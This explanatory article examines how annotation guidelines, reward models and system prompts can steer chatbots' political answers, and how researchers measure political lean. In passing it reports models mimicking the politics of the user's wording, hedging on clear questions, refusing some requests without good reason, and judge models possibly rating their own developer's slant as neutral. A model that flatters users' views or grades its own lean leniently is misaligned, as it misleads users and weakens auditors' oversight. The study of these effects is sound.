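# How far annotation guidelines can steer a model's politics, and how to detect it

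## How do instructions to annotators end up in a model's answers?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by estimating what should come next. Developers shape how these models answer by having people, and increasingly other models, grade candidate answers during training. Developers or their contractors pay these people, called annotators (or tutors or raters at some companies), to write, rate or compare answers. Annotators work from annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on which answers to prefer. Many of these instructions concern accuracy, length or tone. Some concern politics, either openly, such as a rule about abortion, or indirectly, such as a rule about when an answer may express an opinion.

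A developer who rewrites a guideline may change what a chatbot tells its users about contested subjects, and outsiders may have no way to know. The size of the change, and whether outsiders can detect it, depend on the steps between the written rule and the reply. Suppose, for example, that a user asks a chatbot to assess a proposal to raise the minimum wage by a third. Supporters expect higher earnings for low-paid workers, opponents expect employers to cut jobs or hours, and the answer can give more weight to either view.

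### Pretraining and example answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Annotators don't grade anything at this stage. The model picks up grammar, facts and a wide range of opinions, including what unions, employers, economists and forum users have written about minimum wages. A pretrained model might continue the wage question as any of them would, or might not treat it as a question at all.

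Developers then have to select the behaviour they want from this range. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers can select the correct answer in that case, but for the minimum wage somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like.

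That selection happens in post-training, the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the steps that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a pretrained model. In the first step, the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Guidelines affect the model at this step by changing what annotators write. An annotator told to give the main arguments on each side and no verdict will answer the wage question differently from one told to give a clear conclusion with reasons, and the model will imitate whichever kind of answer it is trained on.

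Post-training can have a large effect with relatively little computation. For the largest model in that project, OpenAI's two post-training runs took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, yet annotators preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

### Preference data and the reward model

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so in the second step the model generates several answers to the same prompt and annotators rank them. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and these pairs are called preference data.

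Three answers to the wage question could all be accurate and well written but differ in emphasis. One stresses higher pay for the poorest workers, another stresses lost jobs and pressure on small firms, and the third sets out both effects and concludes that the balance depends on the size of the rise and on local wages. An annotator without instructions would have to rely on personal judgement, including their politics, to rank them. A guideline replaces part of that judgement. A rule that favours presenting both sides puts the third answer on top, while one that favours attention to the worst-off probably promotes the first. A rule can affect the ranking without mentioning politics. "Be brief and commit to a clear answer" would push the balanced answer to the bottom and leave the annotator to choose between the two one-sided ones.

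OpenAI told annotators how to make choices of this sort on other subjects. When they ranked text continuations for toxicity and all the candidates were plausible, they were told to prioritize differences in toxicity over differences in plausibility. On the main task, annotators also recorded whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement.

Annotators cannot grade every answer that a model produces during the next stage of training, so the developer trains a reward model to do it. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts these scores so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher, and a wider gap represents a higher probability that annotators prefer that answer. The training data includes the annotators' choices but not the guideline's text, and the reward model reproduces those choices imperfectly. In a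 test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data, and about 70% of other annotators' choices. A rule in the guideline should clearly affect the scores if annotators apply it consistently across many prompts, but it may have very little effect if they apply it rarely or interpret it differently.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without any human labels. It also penalized the model for moving too far from the version trained on example answers, which limits how much the scores can change its answers. Through this step, a rule can affect answers to questions that annotators never saw. Even if no annotator ranked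 an answer about a one-third rise in the minimum wage, the reward model will score one based on what it learned from similar comparisons.

The scores can also affect the model in ways nobody intended. OpenAI had told its annotators to reward "epistemic humility," or willingness to admit uncertainty. The trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions, giving several possible answers when one was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was partly responsible, because it may have led annotators to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference. They did not test this by training a second model under a different instruction. If a model hedged this way on the wage question, readers might mistake the hedging for balance.

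The researchers listed themselves, along with the annotators, among the people whose preferences the model had ended up with, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also called for more research on how different instruction sets affect the data and, through it, the model.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data in a shorter procedure. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the model directly on the preference pairs, without building a reward model or running reinforcement learning. For each pair, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. The adjustment is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. DPO has the same mathematical objective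 as the longer procedure.

For the wage question, the guideline enters at much the same point under DPO, because it still determines which answer in the pair counts as preferred. If outsiders could get hold of a reward model, they could use it to score rival answers on the minimum wage and look for a tilt, but DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model.

Whichever method developers use, they have to deal with disagreement among annotators. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They note that a single reward model tends to average over people who disagree, so majority preferences prevail. A detailed guideline narrows the range of ratings earlier, because annotators who disagree about the minimum wage, for example, have to grade answers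 by the same standard.

### When a model does the grading

Developers now use models for much of the grading. The grader receives a prompt, one or more answers and a written standard, and its output is used in training in place of a human rating. The standard may be a short rubric or a constitution, which is a set of written principles. Rafailov and colleagues described this line of work in 2023 and noted that the human contribution could be limited to the text of a rubric.

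Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training," which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic has trained models on politically relevant traits since early 2024. One trait is trying to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

A change to the guideline's wording takes effect faster, and probably more uniformly, when a model does the grading. Human annotators must each learn, remember and apply a new sentence, and the comparisons they made under the old wording stay in the dataset unless someone removes them. With a model as grader, the developer can edit the sentence and regrade all the stored answers. If the new sentence favours answers that mention small employers, every stored comparison about the minimum wage can change without any annotator having seen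 the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that models grade more consistently than people do, though it comes from evaluation rather than training. When Anthropic had models judge whether pairs of political answers were even-handed, meaning that opposing sides got equally good help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92% of cases and with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. If model graders are equally consistent during training, disagreement among them will weaken a rule's effect less.

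Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and risks enforcing a narrow set of values. But a company can publish a constitution, whereas the working habits of a team of contractors are much harder to inspect. A constitution makes detection harder in one way, however, because fewer people need to see a rule before it takes effect, so fewer might question it.

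### The system prompt

A developer can also change a chatbot's answers without training, by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. An edit takes effect as soon as the developer deploys it and can be reversed just as quickly. Anthropic regularly updates the prompt for its Claude app and has used it to ask for balanced information and no unsolicited political opinions. Such instructions could turn a firm verdict on the minimum wage into a survey of arguments. The company reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but warns that it is not foolproof.

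This makes it harder to trace an answer back to a guideline. Businesses that build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface can write their own instructions and need not follow the standards Anthropic sets for its app. The same model may therefore assess the wage proposal differently in two products. A sudden change in a chatbot's answers is also weak evidence of a new annotation guideline, because an edited system prompt could cause it overnight.

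### Political lean, political steering and open policy

A political lean is a measured tendency to favour one side, whatever its cause. If a model regularly gives more weight to the pay gains from a minimum wage than to the possible job losses, it has a lean on that question. The cause might be the pretraining text, the annotators' own views, or a rule about compassion whose writers never thought of wages. Political steering is a developer's deliberate attempt to produce a lean. It can fail, or it can partly cancel an existing lean in the other direction, which moves the model's score closer to the centre. Measuring a model's answers can show that it has a lean, but rarely shows by itself whether the developer intended it.

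Training for even-handedness falls somewhere between the two. The developer is deliberately shaping political answers, but with the stated aim of having no lean. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how political bias is defined, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Giving both sides of the wage debate equal space will look fair to some readers but distorted to those who think the evidence clearly favours one side.

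If a developer discloses its policy, users can allow for it, as readers do when they know a newspaper's editorial line. Anthropic has disclosed its policy by publishing its aims for political answers, examples of the traits and the system prompt. A developer with a concealed policy could use the same training methods while telling users nothing or claiming to have no policy.

Disclosure appears to change how people respond, at least when it names a side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants pushed back more. A vaguer warning may do less. In a *Just the Facts* (2026) experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably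 weaken its effect. The experiments covered different beliefs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to think that users need to know which way a model leans as well as that somebody is trying to influence them.

### Why the size of the effect matters

Steering through guidelines would mostly reach users as a slight tilt in ordinary answers, and such a tilt seems to persuade weakly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage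 point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Other experiments fit this pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers in conversations meant to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models shifted opinion when researchers instructed them to argue a side, but their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot, and a one-point shift across an electorate could decide a close vote. But the covert chatbot in the experiment argued against its user at every opportunity, so a reworded guideline that only slightly changes how a model describes the minimum wage would probably move opinion less.

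## What have annotators been told about politics?

Outsiders have seen only a few of the guidelines annotators work from. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of theirs, journalists have reported on internal documents from xAI and Apple, and the Chinese government has issued standards for what companies' guidelines should contain.

OpenAI published extracts from its instructions to annotators in 2022, together with the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues described above. It asked annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it counted language that denigrated particular groups as a harm. It told them to put helpfulness first when grading answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. These criteria can affect political answers even though they don't favor a side in any policy debate. Two annotators reading the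 same argument for lower immigration might disagree about whether it denigrates immigrants, and the one who thinks it does will mark it down.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded to build Grok, gave its annotators explicitly political instructions. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the documents that the company used to train new annotators, whom it calls tutors. According to CBS News, which summarised the investigation, xAI instructed tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Critics use the first term for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects, and the second for campaigns to shun people over their opinions. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also draws on Business Insider, adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism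 and other progressive topics.

The documents also contained two principles that appear to favour neither side. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. A tutor grading answers about the minimum wage would have to decide which principle applies. An answer that presents both sides should win if the tutor thinks the evidence is mixed, but lose as false balance if the tutor thinks one side is wrong. The second principle therefore relies heavily on the judgement of tutors whose employer had already told them to watch for the faults of one political camp.

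xAI's defence of this approach is that it corrects a slant. PolitiFact reports that Musk sees Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning. In remarks that Built In quotes, he said xAI would have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". An instruction to look for progressive bias could offset an existing left lean. But if Grok started near the centre, or if tutors applied the instruction to accurate statements that happen to sound progressive, it could have pushed the model to the right. The text alone can't settle which of these happened.

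Musk also looked for political training material outside the tutor team. He asked users of X, his social network, for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". CBS News notes that nobody outside the company knows whether xAI used the replies, or how it checked them.

Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* put xAI's tutor team at about 1,500 workers and contractors, with advertised pay of $35 to $65 an hour. It also reported that at least nine senior members of the annotation team had apparently lost access to their work accounts over one weekend. With that much turnover among senior staff, the instructions that Business Insider saw in February 2025 may no longer be in force. These accounts of the tutor documents all come from one investigation, so several outlets repeating that xAI warned tutors about "woke ideology" adds little independent confirmation.

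### Apple's two versions

For Apple, reporters had two versions of the guidelines to compare, which was more useful than having only one. Apple hires TransPerfect, a translation and data company, to help assess the models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. About 200 people do this work in Barcelona. In September 2025, Politico reported that it had seen the guidelines they used from 2024 into early 2025 and a new version that Apple issued in March 2025. The new version arrived shortly after Donald Trump returned to office, as MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) pointed out.

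9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* lists the differences Politico found. Apple removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics, which already included LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories in general. It asked annotators to pay closer attention to what the model said about Trump's supporters and about Apple itself. The new version also gave more detail on handling questions about Trump, but did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

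Both companies denied the report. Apple told Politico, "Claims that we've shifted this approach or policy are completely false." It said it follows its four published Responsible AI principles at every step from training to evaluation. It also said that it trains its own models and has outside vendors evaluate them on structured topics, including sensitive ones, so that they handle a wide range of questions responsibly. Apple said it updates these topics regularly to improve the models. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims "completely false". He said the company had received more than 70 guideline updates over the past year and that "none of these changed any policy, which has remained consistent". Politico noted that Shawe did not specify which claims he meant.

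Neither statement disputes the specific edits. 9to5Mac made this point about Apple, and AppleInsider, which was much more sceptical of Politico's story, also noted that the companies denied a change in "policy" but did not deny updating the guidelines. The two sides may be using "policy" differently. A company can delete a section on systemic racism, so that annotators no longer have it, and still sincerely maintain that its policy of handling sensitive topics responsibly hasn't changed.

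The edits are better documented than any political motive for them. The removed sections and the new caution about diversity policies fit the theory that Apple wanted to avoid a conflict with the administration, which was publicly attacking such policies. Crimea and Kashmir fit it less well, and look more like the concerns of a company that sells phones in nearly every country. The timing is weak evidence by itself because, with more than 70 updates a year, some revision was bound to follow the inauguration regardless of motive.

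It is also unclear what the label "sensitive" led annotators to do. If they started to prefer answers that hedge, the model might have become less willing to endorse diversity programmes, which would be a shift to the right. On vaccines, the same preference could lead the model to express doubt about well-established facts. If the label only led annotators to check such answers more carefully, the change might have had no consistent direction.

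In its statement, Apple describes the vendors' job as evaluating models and doesn't mention using their ratings in training. If Apple used the Barcelona ratings only to measure quality, the new guidelines would have affected the model indirectly, by changing which faults Apple's engineers heard about and decided to fix.

### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic voluntarily published its political instructions, a selection of the traits it rewards during training. They are written in the first person, as if Claude were describing itself. Under one, Claude does not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising or propaganda. Under another, it discusses subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without giving a personal opinion. Under a third, it should respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive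 viewpoints" when discussing cultural change. Anthropic doesn't explain why it included the third. It may be meant to offset a progressive lean that the model would otherwise have. That purpose would partly resemble xAI's stated aim, although under Anthropic's instruction Claude should respect both sets of values.

Under the traits, Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on issues that it believes are complex and on which reasonable people can disagree, so whoever applies the traits, whether a person or a model, has to judge which issues those are. A grader who thinks economists have largely settled the effects of a moderate minimum wage would accept a firm answer, but one who thinks the question is open would mark the same answer down. xAI's rule against false balance depends on the same judgement, and Apple tries to make it in advance with its list of sensitive topics. Much of a guideline's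 political content may therefore lie in which questions it treats as settled and which as open, and a company can change that without writing anything that sounds partisan.

Another trait is that Claude should offer objective data rather than push people to challenge their perspectives. This rule sounds neutral and protects users from being lectured, but a user who holds a false belief about crime or vaccines may need to hear that it is false. Anthropic addresses this elsewhere by listing factual accuracy among the behaviours it wants on any topic, but a grader still has to weigh accuracy against this trait when the two conflict.

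No outside reporter has checked this selection against Anthropic's internal documents. The company says it regularly revises the traits, and the published examples aren't individually dated, so readers can't tell which versions shaped which models.

### China's national standards

In China the state sets requirements for annotation guidelines, and companies write guidelines to meet them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the country's standards agency issued three standards for generative AI in April 2025, which took effect on 1 November. Their GB/T prefix marks them as recommended, so companies are formally free to depart from them, though that freedom is probably limited in practice. The broadest of the three, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public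 opinion.

This standard lists 31 risks in training data and in models' answers. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, and harm to national security or to the "national image". It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other governments restrict too. Later groups deal with discrimination, business violations and the rights of individuals. Harm to the national image is a much looser category than incitement and could include accurate criticism of the government. Under the standard, companies' annotation rules for safety should cover all 31 risks.

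A model can't satisfy the standard by refusing to talk about politics. It must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Developers must test this with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set must cover China's system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", people whom the state honours for dying in its service. A chatbot therefore has to say something about the Chinese political system, and at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. These rules leave a fairly narrow range of acceptable answers on that subject.

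The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) requires a company's guidelines to give annotators explanations and examples that enable them to write "positively guiding" answers that avoid the risk when a prompt touches on one. In preference data, the answer marked as preferred must not contain any of the risks. The standard recommends including at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, which would come to 6,200, and making safety examples at least 3% of all annotations. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), put the safety share at 30% of the annotations used for fine-tuning.

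The annotation standard also limits how much annotators can depart from the rules. They must pass an exam on the relevant laws and the annotation rules, and must retrain and retake it when the rules change significantly. Annotators may not review their own work, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety item. If more than 5% of the safety items fail the check, the company must discard the batch. These controls make annotators more consistent, which probably makes Chinese rules more effective than the same wording would be with a loosely managed team of contractors.

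The third standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), also covers earlier stages of training. It bars developers from using a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks above. Developers who train on foreign data, which includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must mix in a reasonable proportion of domestic data. The standard also recommends checking annotations and other fine-tuning data for conflicts with human values or ethics, though it doesn't define those values. A Chinese model may thus have a political lean before any annotator grades its answers, which makes it hard to tell how much of its final lean comes from annotation.

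Chinese regulators present all this as a matter of safety. The annotation standard's introduction lists the dangers it is meant to address as incomplete rules, poorly managed staff and unclear checks. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, judged that an earlier draft of the basic standard was mostly about preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The list of risks supports both descriptions, since it includes subversion as well as privacy and intellectual property. The political items are steering by the definition used here, because the state deliberately requires developers to favour one side. The state has disclosed this requirement more openly than xAI or Apple disclosed their instructions.

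However, the standards disclose only categories. The worked examples in the annotation standard are about a trip to Beijing, pirated software and a perpetual motion machine, so they don't show what a "positively guiding" answer about Taiwan or the 1989 protests should look like. Companies decide that in their own guidelines. Many companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, helped write the standards, and DeepSeek helped draft the basic one. It is unclear how strictly they follow the standards. In its introduction to the translated basic standard, CSET questioned whether the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

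### From an instruction to an effect

A guideline can provide evidence of intent, which a model's answers rarely do. An instruction to look for "woke ideology" shows that someone at xAI wanted tutors to pay attention to such content. Dated versions of a guideline can also show that a company changed its wording, as Apple did, even when the company and its critics disagree about why.

Neither kind of evidence shows what happened to the model. For example, in Anthropic's own evaluation of even-handedness from November 2025, Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. Someone who had read only the two companies' instructions would probably have expected Claude to score clearly higher. The result doesn't prove that xAI's instructions had no effect, since a model can help both sides equally well and still lean to one side when a user asks for its view. xAI may also have used different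 guidelines for Grok 4 from those Business Insider saw.

The known guidelines are also an unusual sample, because companies tend to publish rules that make them look fair and journalists tend to pursue documents that look scandalous. Most guidelines fit neither description and remain unseen, so the lack of a leak from a particular company is very weak evidence that it isn't steering its models.

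## How is a model's political lean measured?

Most annotation guidelines are private, so outsiders who suspect steering usually have to start from a model's answers. Researchers have built several tests that score these answers, but the results often conflict, partly because the tests measure different things. For example, a model can do well on a test that forces it to choose between policies and badly on one that checks whether it helps conservative and progressive users equally well, or the reverse.

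### Survey questions and forced choices

The simplest approach borrows from opinion polling. A researcher asks a model how strongly it agrees that the government should raise the minimum wage, does the same for other issues, and compares the answers with those of different groups of voters. If they resemble Democrats' answers more than Republicans', the model leans left by this measure. Survey designers try to keep partisan language out of such questions, which is why *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) took its baseline questions from the national election surveys of the United States, Britain and Australia.

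Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a list of answers, and a model's written answers can differ from the options it selects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put matched questions in both formats to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two kinds of answer fell on the same side of the issue in only about 71% of cases.

A forced-choice test removes the middle option. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two US policy proposals, drawn from a list of 136, they would prefer the government to implement, and accepted only "A" or "B". From many of these choices they estimated how much each model favoured each policy, then placed the models on a scale with American politicians. Kamala Harris scores −9.6 on this scale and Mitt Romney +9.5. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok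 4.3 +3.0.

These positions are approximate. The politicians' preferences came from a language model imitating them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so many of the closest choices that the researchers left it out. Claude also refused some, and the researchers counted each refusal as a tie, which probably moved its score towards the middle. Forced choices also don't measure what a model does when a user leaves it free to lay out both sides.

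### Reference texts and human raters

Phan and colleagues also scored open answers on an anchored scale. For a prompt such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two anchor answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores other models' answers, then rated each new answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparing it with the anchors. An answer halfway between them scored 3.

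This method picks up tone and emphasis, which a forced choice misses, but its results depend on the anchors. If the right-wing anchor is more extreme than the left-wing one, the midpoint moves to the right and a balanced answer will look left-leaning. Phan and colleagues checked their anchors for this problem but did not test human-written ones. Even with perfect anchors, the midpoint is only halfway between two slanted texts, and on an issue such as the minimum wage, the evidence might favour a point closer to one of them.

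Researchers can also ask people to rate the slant of a model's answers. In a Stanford study that Harrison (2025) describes, Americans did this for answers on contentious topics, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean. Their agreement is informative because one might expect each party to see bias against itself. But these ratings measure perception, and many people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted. Recruiting a new panel for every model release is also slow and expensive.

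### Matched requests: Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Paired Prompts, the even-handedness evaluation from November 2025 mentioned earlier, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis of evidence and funny stories.

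A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, reads both answers and gives three scores. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both requests got similarly deep, engaged and well-supported help. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The second score measures whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and the third records refusals.

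The even-handedness scores already given for Grok 4 (96%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) come from that first round. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 had similar even-handedness scores but differed on the other measures. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers and Grok in 34%, while Opus refused 5% of requests and Grok almost none. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be balanced, so the comparison may have favored Claude somewhat.

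Newer Claude models score in the same range or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

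For other companies' newer models, the best figures come from Phan and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's questions themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. They also got 90% for Claude Opus 4.7, five points below Anthropic's figure. A different judge or different settings could explain that gap, which is wider than the spread among the top four models in the original test.

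A model that writes equally fierce propaganda for both sides would get full marks for even-handedness on this test, which limits the test's use against steering. Phan and colleagues therefore gave separate scores for how helpful the answers were and whether their rhetoric was consistent across each pair, using their own set of 50 matched topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Adding Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its consistency from 39% to 51% but cut its helpfulness from 64% to 52%. The prompt apparently made Claude more balanced mainly by making it more cautious.

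Topics are hard to match. The 50 pairs include one that matches drag shows with beauty pageants and another that matches empathy with logic. A model that treats the two topics in such a pair differently may be responding to differences that have little to do with politics.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, in five versions running from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, one charged version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and its counterpart describes the country as "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without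 good reason.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often political answers are biased.

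Anthropic compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI compares each answer with a written standard of objectivity. OpenAI's test can therefore detect a model that flatters activists on both sides equally, which Anthropic's main score would miss. But OpenAI's overall score doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favoured the left and one that always favoured the right could both score 0.1. OpenAI's test is also harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of the grading instructions, whereas Anthropic released its full set of questions and grading prompts.

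### Why the instruments disagree about Grok

Grok 4's 96% seems hard to reconcile with *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), which placed seven of eight models left of centre and only Grok on the right. The benchmark gives models 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of growing pressure. In one, the model's city becomes a sanctuary city, which limits cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and a friend approves. The model has to describe its thoughts and feelings. Later stages add conflicting loyalties, a deadline and a final outcome. Three judge models rate the answers on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing, and the ratings are combined into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

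Anthropic tested Grok 4, while Khetan and Khetan tested Grok 4.1. xAI could have changed the model's politics between versions, but the scores can be explained without such a change. A model could write equally strong essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still vote against an increase when playing a town councillor. In the role-play, Grok 4.1 opposed a $25 minimum wage, as did Claude, whose overall score leaned left.

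Phan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can be even-handed without being politically centrist, or the reverse. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat political opposites consistently, and its score on Anthropic's questions rose from 82% to 98%. On their policy scale it moved from −8.1 to −5.0, still well on the Democratic side. Grok 4.3 was the closest to the middle of the models they placed on that scale, yet it had the lowest even-handedness score.

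Grok's position on the right is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Khetan and Khetan report three different overall scores for it, −22.7, −17.8 and −7.8, and the last is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their scoring counts "moral certainty" as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one, so blunt answers score further right and hedged ones further left, whatever policy they support. This may be why a deliberately balanced test answer scored +15.5 instead of zero. If +15.5 is taken as the neutral point, the other seven models, which averaged between about 25 and 39, lean left by less than their scores imply, and Grok leans right by more. Bluntness can't explain all of Grok's result, because Grok also scored about half as high as the other models on egalitarianism.

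A left–right scale can miss a lean on issues that don't divide left from right. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international. DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while the other eight models took the opposite position. An American test built on gun control and abortion would not detect this lean, although it is the kind one would expect the Chinese standards to produce.

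### Wording and the user's own politics

All these scores make sense only if a model has a position to measure. Alali and colleagues tested this by asking about each issue in several ways: directly, with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in the languages of the countries involved. In 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same across all versions. Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, and Grok-3-mini on five. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. The researchers set the models to give varied answers, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

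Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten topics and found that a model's stated position moves towards the politics that the user's message conveys, which they call ideological mimicry. Word swaps, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Questions with a built-in political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services, produced differences of 1.14 points. The word swaps alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

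Telling a model about the user's politics also clearly changed its answers. When a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative asked the same question, the answers differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

A model's tendency to mimic its users' politics makes steering harder to detect in two ways. An audit that uses one side's vocabulary will find a lean partly caused by its own wording. And if a new version of a model flatters users more, its developer could appear to have moved it left or right, depending on who asks the questions. Auditors can address both problems by asking each question in neutral language and in each side's language, then recording how much the answers change.

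### Can a model judge its own developer's slant?

Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as judges. A news article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected to having GPT-5 thinking grade GPT-5 because the judge also learned from opinionated sources. A judge that shares the slant of the model it grades may score that slant as neutral, so a developer that steered its models could pass its own test without cheating.

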